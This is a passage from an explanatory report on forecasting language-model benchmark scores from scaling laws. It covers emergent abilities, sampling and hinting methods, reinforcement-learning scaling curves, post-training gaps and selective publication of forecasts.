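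Developers usually want to forecast the average score over a whole benchmark. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that fluctuations in the probabilities of the wrong options don't cancel out in that average. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and the three wrong options a total of 0.24. If it splits the 0.24 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.08 and the model scores 100%. If it puts all 0.24 on one wrong option each time, it scores zero, even though the average probabilities are the same.

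Two-stage forecasts deal with this by assuming that the target model will divide its probability among the wrong options roughly as the models used to fit the S-curve did. The results in the previous section suggest that this assumption is often accurate enough, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

The Brier score, which is smoother, doesn't solve the problem either. It adds up the squared differences between the options' shares and the ideal shares (100% for the correct answer and zero for the rest), so lower is better. In the example above, it worsens from 0.42 to 0.61 even though the correct answer's probability doubles. In the real data, it tracked compute about as poorly as the shares did.

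Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether these trends would extrapolate and how much they would help. One reason for doubt is that Bhagia and colleagues tried an intermediate quantity that took account of the wrong options and got larger errors than with task loss alone.

### When the small models score zero

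Benchmarks with written answers don't have listed wrong options, but small models can improve on them and still score zero. Suppose three ladder models have true pass rates of 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.1% on a benchmark with 200 questions. The best is ten times as likely to solve a question as the worst, but with one attempt per question, there is a 76% chance that all three score exactly zero. A forecaster could fit those three zeros with a curve that rises just beyond the ladder or with one that stays flat for another five orders of magnitude.

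In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance and then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOPs of training compute, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³, so the point at which one family began to improve would have been the wrong prediction for the other.

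A benchmark score that stays flat as training compute grows can mislead people into thinking that more compute won't help. On Word in Context, where a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance at about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which Google later trained with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much compute, scored above chance.

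### Are the jumps real?

Wei and colleagues had already noted that the scoring might hide gradual progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the loss on the correct answers improved with model size even among small models whose scores were flat. But the improvement in loss didn't let them predict when the scores would start to rise.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, went further and argued that the choice of metric creates the jump. In their simple model, the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N, so the probability of getting a token right is

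p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. If the answer has L tokens and all of them must be correct, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

This treats the tokens as independent, which isn't quite true, as they acknowledge. The table gives the results for a five-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
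| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount from each row to the next. Counting only fully correct answers makes the model seem to learn almost nothing at first and then improve quickly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. The jumps became smooth curves when the metric counted wrong tokens instead of requiring the whole answer to be correct. Even under the strict metric, the smallest model scored above chance once there were many more test problems. The paper also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

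On BIG-Bench, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, neither of which gives partial credit. This concentration is meaningful because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and no jumps appeared under most of its metrics.

This is a good argument that a sudden rise in score needn't reflect a sudden change in the model, but it doesn't make the score easy to forecast. Someone who needs correct sums can't use answers that are 80% correct, and converting a per-token forecast back into a strict score magnifies any error. For 100-token answers, a forecast of 99% per-token accuracy means that 37% of whole answers will be correct, but if the true per-token accuracy is 98%, only 13% will be.

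Later experiments also found jumps that a smoother metric doesn't remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as pre-training loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

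On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct choice showed the same turning point. The Brier score improved before that point, but it got no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options a 25% probability. The models may only have been learning not to favour one option for no reason. The early improvement therefore does not necessarily support the mirage argument, because a metric can improve smoothly without any improvement in the skill being tested.

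If the turning point depends on loss and not on model size, a developer can forecast the loss and work out when a model will reach the turning point. But the developer has to know the loss at which the turning point occurs, and can't learn it from runs that haven't reached it. The value of 2.2 also applies only to this tokenizer and data mixture.

Another possibility is that chance determines which runs acquire a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times with different random seeds. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs generalising well and others hardly at all. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

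Random variation between runs can make a benchmark score jump even when the chance of learning a skill rises gradually with size. Suppose 10% of runs learn a skill at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the third. A developer who trains one run of each size has an 81% chance of seeing failure at the first size and success at the third, with a jump somewhere between them. Another developer with the same recipe might see the jump at a different size.

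Zhao and colleagues found the same two clusters when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. They also tested a real benchmark, MMLU. Training many large models from scratch was impractical, so they took a 500-million-parameter model, randomly reset part of its last layer and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because the models didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or better.

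Much of that split comes from learning the multiple-choice format rather than the subject matter, and resetting a layer is only a rough substitute for training from scratch. It is therefore unclear how much the largest training runs depend on luck in this way. If they do depend on it, an accurate forecast would have to give both the chance that the target run learns the skill and its likely score if it does.

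The dispute is partly about what counts as emergent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability is still emergent if it jumps under a right-or-wrong metric but improves steadily under a finer one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers don't yet know which jumps reflect a real change in how the model works.

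Forecasting a benchmark score depends on whether some measurable quantity improves in the small models before the score does, and whether its relationship to the score will hold in the large one. Sometimes the trend in the small models points the wrong way, as it did on the Hindsight Neglect task.

### How many benchmarks follow a simple trend?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common these problems are across the 46 benchmarks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Scores followed a straight line when plotted against a transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, on only 18 of the benchmarks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, had no clear trend or rose suddenly.

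Some of the 61% of benchmarks that did not fit a linear form may still be possible to forecast. All 46 results came from one earlier study, whose models were small by current standards, and some benchmarks with no visible trend may just have been too hard for them. Lourie, Hu and Cho also tested for a linear form, so they count a score that follows an S-curve as irregular, although two-stage methods exist to fit such curves.

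Benchmark scores are hard to predict from loss partly because the relationship between the two depends on which held-out text the developer uses to measure loss. One study compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, models from both collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss.

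On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked like better training data than C4 when loss was measured on C4, but worse when loss was measured on code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

Details of the test can also change the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results from Gadre and colleagues and from DataDecide on ten shared benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in DataDecide's. The two projects used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, the DataDecide models seemed to have no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was visible in Gadre and colleagues' results, which covered a wider range.

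Simple mistakes can also look like unpredictable scaling. One version of the testing software that Gadre and colleagues used had an error in the answer key for Social IQa, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left that benchmark out of their analysis.

All this makes it riskier to use an S-curve fitted to other models, as Meta and Marin did. A forecaster can at least run every model through the same test.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

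If a score of zero hides a small chance of success, sampling more answers can reveal it. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The estimated pass rate is r/K, where r is the number of successes and K is the number of attempts. If the first success comes on the 2,000th attempt, the estimate is 0.05%.

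An estimate of the pass rate from one success is very rough. If the true rate is 0.05%, the first success will come between the 103rd and the 5,990th attempt about 90% of the time, giving estimates from about 0.02% to 1%. The estimate is also too high on average (about 0.38% in this case), so averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve the problem. Waiting for two successes lowers the average to about 0.1%, which is still twice the true rate.

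Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted a law of the same form as OpenAI's to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the pass rate of a model with 2.4 billion. They tried fitting one curve to the average pass rate and a separate curve to each question, using the loss on the reference answer where successes were too rare.

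| Benchmark and training data | Actual pass rate | One curve for the average | A curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract is the relative error in the first row, the smallest of the four. On Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a string of emojis, the same method's prediction was 19% too high. That is still impressive for a pass rate of about one in 400, which an ordinary test with one attempt per question could easily measure as zero.

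However, the extrapolation was short, because each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and the target therefore used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. PassUntil shows that small models provide a usable signal, but not how far ahead a forecaster can extend it. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where random guessing succeeds within a few attempts.

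More sampling didn't make every task predictable. Hu, Liu and colleagues also tried eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, performance improved faster than the law predicted, by a widening margin. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

The need to get every step of a hard task right provably can't account for sudden improvement, though it is a popular explanation. If the success rate on each step follows the scaling law, the success rate on the whole task improves more slowly as models grow, because the hardest step increasingly limits it.

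Their alternative explanation is that a model may have more than one method of solving a problem. Suppose one method works occasionally in small models but improves slowly with scale, while another starts out worse and improves quickly. The first accounts for nearly all the successes in small models, and the second takes over in large ones. A curve fitted to the small models would then describe the first method and forecast the large models poorly. A formula that allows for two such methods fitted their results better than the basic law, but it also has more constants, so the better fit is weak evidence. They describe their own check as superficial.

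### Giving small models part of the solution

A forecaster can also make the questions easier instead of giving a small model more attempts. *Hinted Scaling Laws* makes them easier by including part of a worked solution in the prompt. The hint is either the beginning of the solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. The hint level, H, is the fraction of the solution shown, so H = 0 is the original benchmark.

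The researchers fitted one formula to the scores of all the small models at every hint level:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)/(1 + e^(−z)))

z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

Here C is the logarithm of compute, F is a floor for models that can't yet do the task, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of an S-curve. All the values except C and H come from the fit. The forecast of a large model's ordinary score sets C to the logarithm of that model's compute and H to zero.

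The formula assumes that hints and compute can substitute for each other. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 10, raising the hint level by 0.2 would help as much as using ten times the compute. Small models with hints would then cover the part of the S-curve that large models reach without hints.

A useful hint has to help the better small models more than the worse ones. If the tester gave a model the final answer on a random 30% of questions, every model with a true score of zero would score 30%, which would not help the forecaster.

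The Delphi models provide the clearest test because they share a recipe. Those below 10²² FLOPs score between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, but when half the words of the solution are visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scores above 7%. The most accurate forecast used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger "teacher" model with the full solution in its prompt influenced the choice of each token as the small model wrote its answer.

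When fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, this method predicted the 10²³-FLOP model's score to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard S-curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOPs. The hinted forecast is a strong result because it extrapolated across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, though it is a backtest.

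The researchers also varied which models they included in the fit. Over nine such choices, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6, so the headline figure doesn't depend on one lucky choice of models. These fits used about three runs with different seeds at each small budget, and the researchers had trained 20 of the runs specially. With only the original run at each budget, the average error was 10.2 points. Extra runs at small budgets take little compute compared with the target run, so a developer using this method should probably train them.

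On the same benchmark, Marin's two-stage method predicted a score close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points when both stages were fitted to small Delphi models. Adding outside models corrected the S-curve, but the forecast was still wrong because the predicted loss was slightly off and the 10²³ model is close to the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in loss produces a large error in score.

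The fall in median error mentioned earlier, from 21 points to 4.3, is for the Delphi models and several families of post-trained models. The main comparison covers five pairs of models and benchmarks:

- Delphi on GSM8K
- Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on AIME, a mathematics competition
- Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects

It excludes Qwen3 on AIME, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on Humanity's Last Exam, whose results are in an appendix. The researchers didn't run Qwen3.5 on AIME. They excluded a pair if every model scored zero without hints, or if every model scored above zero. This sensibly focuses on the cases that hints should help with, but the five pairs therefore aren't representative of all forecasts. It is unclear whether the medians include the pairs in the appendix.

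The standard S-curve is also a weak baseline in these cases. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on AIME, but the actual score was 12%. The forecast that used hints was off by 3 points. Few developers would have trusted the S-curve's forecast, so part of the improvement comes from comparing hints with a curve that had almost nothing to fit. Hints also gave more accurate forecasts than a version of the same formula that used repeated attempts in place of partial solutions, which is a fairer comparison.

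The method needs a correct worked solution to every question. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers got these solutions from frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Partly because of this requirement, they used only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous capabilities, but people would have to write the solutions for any capability that no existing model has.

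## Can the scores of a finished model be forecast after post-training?

Researchers can so far forecast a finished model's scores only roughly. Most of the forecasts above concern pre-trained models, but companies post-train their models before release, and much of a finished model's ability now comes from that stage. Researchers have forecast the second half of a reinforcement-learning run from the first half, and have used public models to estimate what post-trained models can score at a given amount of compute. Both methods are useful to a developer planning a new flagship model, but neither replaces a ladder of small runs that ends in a finished model.

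### Equal losses, unequal models

In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This kind of training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers then add a harness, the software that lets a model use tools. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pre-training supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

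Pre-training loss covers only the first of these. In late 2026 two companies released figures that show the gap. Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

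| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so its losses can't be compared with Anthropic's.)

A two-stage forecast that goes from loss to score would give GPT-4o and o1 the same score, but they are 15 points apart. It would also wrongly rank GPT-4.5 above o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. At that rate, the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is more than three years of progress.

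The gain from post-training keeps changing, so a forecaster can't fix this by adding a constant. The three Claude models have the same loss, but the last scores more than 10 points above the first.

### Extending a reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning may have scaling laws of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one, and settled on an S-curve:

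R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

In the main test, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 53,000 maths problems, minus 1,000 that were held out. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times. The curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding roughly the first 1,500, when scores rise quickly and don't follow the curve. The run then continued to 100,000 GPU-hours. The later scores stayed close to the curve, and the run levelled off at about 65%, close to the fitted ceiling of 64.5%.

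A second test used Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. The researchers fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000, and the match was again close. They also repeated a smaller run three times to measure the effect of chance. The fitted ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so the researchers suggest allowing an error of 2 points.

They prefer the S-curve to a power law because its forecasts are more stable. A power law fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the main run gave a ceiling of 100% when the fit started at 1,500 hours, but 74% when it started at 5,000. The S-curve's ceiling didn't change. This stability is a good reason to choose the S-curve, but doubling the length of a run isn't a hard test of it. In the invented example below, the true pass rate follows an S-curve that starts at 25% and has a ceiling of 65%, with C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours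 and B = 1. The other column shows a power law with a ceiling of 100% that passes through the first two points.

| GPU-hours | S-curve (true) | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 50,000 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| 100,000 | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 64.6% | 75.1% |

Even the wrong curve is off by less than 2 points at twice the compute used in the fit, but the error grows to more than 10 points at 20 times that compute. The steps between commercial models can be this large. Khatri and colleagues put the increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold.

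As with the neural network that continued curves of benchmark scores, a developer has to complete part of the run (here, half) before getting a forecast. The forecast is still useful because it can show which of several recipes deserves a long run. Recipes differ in their ceilings, and an early lead may not last. When the researchers let the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but ended higher. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

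Some recipes don't follow any curve for long. The initial recipe for ScaleRL became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, partly because too many of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. The final version combines components that had proved stable, so these forecasts, like Marin's for Delphi, were accurate for a recipe designed to be predictable.

This pass rate also differs from the scores that companies advertise, because the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on outside tests such as the AIME competition generally rose with the pass rate, but in runs with small batches they stagnated while the pass rate kept improving. An accurate forecast of the pass rate could therefore mislead someone who wanted to know the AIME score.

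*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) follows up this work and questions whether most developers need the S-curve. Its ceiling becomes visible only late in training, and few runs have enough compute to get there. A simpler law does without one:

R(C) = R₀ + B·log(C/C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute and each doubling adds the same number of points. This can't hold forever, since the pass rate would eventually exceed 100%. But both laws fitted the early part of the runs almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, so a good fit can't tell a forecaster whether the ceiling is near. Extrapolations were highly reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and for the average over all tasks. They varied more for coding and planning, where training is noisier.

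Neither law covers a change of base model, which is what a developer needs to know about before pre-training. Scout beat the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute, so a curve fitted to the smaller model would have been badly wrong for the larger one. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that combines pre-training compute, model size and the data for reinforcement learning. (The forecasts that gave small models part of a worked solution did cross model sizes in post-trained families, though only a few families.)

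### Forecasts from public models

Another approach is to use the hundreds of models that other people have released instead of training new ones. These models have different recipes, so the same compute produces different amounts of ability. Ruan and colleagues, whose method Marin adapted for Delphi's benchmark forecasts, account for this by relating compute to a measure of general ability, and that measure to the score they want to predict.

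The study used the scores of 77 pre-trained models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences in the data, showed that the scores are strongly correlated. One component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three explained about 97%. The first component is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

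With one component, S, the method comes down to two formulas:

S = ν + θ·log(C)

log-odds of success = α + β·S

Each family has its own ν and θ, because some recipes turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. All families share α and β, so every public model helps fit the second formula.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 1.0 for a family's model at 10²² FLOPs and 1.6 at 10²³. The first formula then gives 2.2 at 10²⁴. If fitting the public models gives α = −4 and β = 2 for some difficult task, the predicted success rates at the three compute levels are 12%, 31% and 60%. The forecast requires only enough small models from the family to fit its line, because the shape of the S-curve is estimated from other families' models.

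Ruan and colleagues report that they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from models weaker than GPT-3.5. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's compute, so the first formula can't be used. The prediction instead starts from GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. This requires the model to exist already, unlike the forecast that OpenAI made. The method helps someone who wants to know how a new model will do on an expensive test without running the test.

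They also predicted the gains larger models get from two techniques that use extra computation when answering: chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, and self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common. The fit needed only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. This suggests that some of the benefit of longer reasoning is predictable, though unlike reinforcement learning, neither technique changes the model's parameters.

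The researchers registered their fitted laws in advance and promised to update the record of the laws' accuracy as new models came out. The results here are backtests. The registered laws will provide stronger evidence if someone tests them against later releases, and models trained heavily with reinforcement learning would be the most informative. If such training raises a model's agent score much more than its scores on standard benchmarks, α and β will no longer be the same for all models.

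### What can the best post-trained models reach?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer could reach with good post-training after using a given amount of compute on pre-training. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested about 2,000 more models themselves, on six benchmarks. Many of these models are different fine-tuned versions of the same pre-trained model.

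For each benchmark, the boundary is an S-curve that 98% of models at a given compute should fall below. The fitting procedure adds a penalty of 0.98 for each point a model scores above the curve and 0.02 for each point below. Because the penalty per point is 49 times as large above the curve, the total is lowest when only about one model in 50 exceeds it. Using the 98th percentile instead of the highest score limits the effect of outliers. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH. Most models with that much compute score lower, so these figures are closer to a target than to a forecast for any one model.

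To test whether the boundary lasts, they sorted the models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is weak evidence, because a useless boundary at a score of 100% would have every model below it and also be off by only 2 points. The fitting penalty is a better guide because it increases when the boundary is far too high. On newer models, the penalty was about a fifth lower for the S-curve than for a boundary that ignored compute, so compute helps moderately in predicting the best attainable scores.

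The main exception was mathematics, where more of the newer models exceeded the old boundary than intended, and the boundary has kept rising as post-training has improved. IFEval showed a similar but smaller change. Pre-trained models are also furthest below the boundary on these two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mostly tests knowledge, they are already close to the boundary. A forecast of a pre-trained model's score therefore predicts the finished model's score reasonably well on knowledge tests but poorly on mathematics tests.

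The tests cover only amounts of compute that appear in both periods, so they show how accurate a boundary remains over a few months, but not how well it predicts the scores of a model bigger than any in the data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also warn that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary at any level of compute, which would require refitting the curve.

### When the next model has a new recipe

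Recipes change before post-training too. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute. That is at most 2.6 times as much as Meta's largest Llama 3 model used in 2024. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, 2.6 times the compute would lower the Llama model's loss by about 1%. Extending a 2024 curve to the compute of a 2026 model would not have predicted what the 2026 model could do.

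*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Over the following nine months, the old trend implied a drop of less than 0.02, while the new one gives almost 0.12. According to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis, the capability index didn't speed up to the same degree, so a forecaster who had predicted the drop in loss could still have been wrong about the scores.

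Recipes may not account for all of this. OpenAI's chart shows loss by date. Raschka wanted the same data plotted against compute, because without that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the acceleration came from larger runs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the held-out text is a small sample and that a change of tokenizer may have affected the comparison with the earliest models. Mowshowitz still reads the chart as showing that pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

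Correcting an old curve for the compute a new recipe saves can fail, because the saving can change with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that many past improvements lowered loss by more at larger amounts of compute. For example, suppose a new recipe changes the exponent from −0.1 to −0.11 in the invented recipe used earlier to explain curve fitting, which had a loss of 1.7 + 1.5·C^(−0.1). At C = 1,000, the top of the ladder, the old recipe would need twice the compute to match the new one's loss. At C = 1,000,000, the target, it would need four times as much. A developer who measured the saving on the ladder and applied it to the old curve would predict too high a loss.

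These objections are weaker against using scaling laws to plan a single run, because the forecast only has to hold for that run. A developer who changes the recipe can train a new ladder with it, as Marin did when it moved from Delphi to mixture-of-experts models. Kaplan, who has seen more recipes change than most people, still calls loss an excellent research tool and writes that it can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. The changes in recipes don't contradict the successful loss forecasts, which were never meant to cover the next recipe.

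Forecasting works less well for finished models because a company usually has to commit to a pre-training run months before it knows what reinforcement learning it will apply afterwards. It could apply its current post-training recipe to several ladder models and extrapolate their scores to forecast the flagship's score under that recipe. If it then found an improvement as large as the one that raised Khatri and colleagues' ceiling from 52% to 61%, the forecast would be about 9 points too low. Governments and safety researchers have a harder task because they often need to prepare for models whose recipes don't exist yet.

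## What do developers leave out of their published forecasts?

A developer that publishes a forecast usually leaves out something readers need to judge it, such as the size of the error, the date of the prediction, or the other forecasts it made for the same run. OpenAI and Meta, for example, gave no numerical errors. These omissions don't show that either company hid a failure, but they keep readers from knowing whether a company made one accurate forecast or published the best of twelve.

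Some developers explain what they left out. A developer could also publish only its best results without saying so. Often, though, the information is missing, perhaps because nobody thought to include it, and readers can't distinguish this from undisclosed selection.

### Where selection can enter

| Choice | Published case | What readers can learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Which forecasts to announce | OpenAI predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance | No list of other attempts (omission) |
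| Which part of a benchmark to plot | OpenAI plotted one of six groups of HumanEval problems | The grouping, the exclusions and one miss (disclosed selection) |
| Which benchmark to plot | Meta plotted only ARC Challenge for Llama 3 | No reason for the choice (omission) |
| Which results to put in the abstract | The abstract on the OLMo ladder covers four of eight benchmarks | All eight errors, in the body of the paper (disclosed selection) |
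| Which formula to prefer | Krajewski and colleagues preferred a simple law to a more flexible curve | The errors of both (disclosed selection) |
| When to fix the prediction | Meta's plot for Llama 3 | No date (omission) |

The table has no example of undisclosed selection. It probably wouldn't have one even if the practice were common, because outsiders would normally learn of it only from an audit or a leak.

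Developers also choose which small runs to include in the fit. In the *(Mis)Fitting* survey, Li and colleagues note that the smallest models or datasets can produce outliers that researchers may need to drop, and they cite three studies as examples. Dropping such outliers is often right. In the invented recipe from the explanation of curve fitting, the true loss is 1.7 + 1.5·C^(−0.1), the ladder runs are at C = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the target is at 1,000,000. If poor tuning makes the smallest run's loss 1% too high, a least-squares fit to all four runs predicts a loss of 2.125 for the target, 2.3% above the true value of 2.077. A fit to the other three runs predicts the true value.

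The bad fit passes within 0.2% of every run, so the developer can't spot the problem by looking at the curve. A careful person might choose either fit before the target run, so a developer who already knows the result can choose the fit that matches it and still give a good reason. Dropping one run usually changes a fit much more when the ladder has four runs than when it has a hundred. Many of the papers in the survey don't give the number of data points behind each law. Those that do used between four and several hundred, mostly fewer than 50.

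Developers also leave out how thoroughly they tuned each small run. Lourie and colleagues showed that this can decide whether a scaling law appears at all. A plot with one point per model size doesn't show how many combinations of settings the developer tried for each point. A developer can legitimately keep tuning until the curve looks smooth, as long as it stops before seeing the target run's result. But someone who repeats the work with less tuning could get a very different curve.

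### How much can selection flatter a forecast?

Suppose a company forecasts its next model's scores on twelve benchmarks, and its errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 7 points. (The OLMo ladder's errors were slightly smaller, equivalent to 5 or 6 points.) Any one forecast has about an 11% chance of landing within 1 point of the actual score. The chance that at least one of the twelve does so is

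1 − (1 − 0.1136)^12 ≈ 0.76

Half of this company's forecasts miss by more than 4.7 points, but the best of the twelve typically misses by only half a point. If the company published only its best four forecasts, their average error would be about 1.7 points, compared with 5.6 for all twelve.

A much better forecaster, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, lands within 1 point 68% of the time on a benchmark chosen in advance, six times as often as the first company. Such a hit is good evidence of skill. But if both can pick their best benchmark afterwards, the better forecaster almost always has a hit to show, and the first company has one 76% of the time. The better forecaster is then only 1.3 times as likely to have a hit to publish, so a published hit is weak evidence of skill.

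Errors on different benchmarks aren't independent. For example, if a company's loss forecast is too high, the scores it derives from that loss will tend to be too low. The next table shows the chance of at least one hit when every pair of errors has the same correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that at least one of twelve lands within 1 point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 48% |
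| 1 | 11% |

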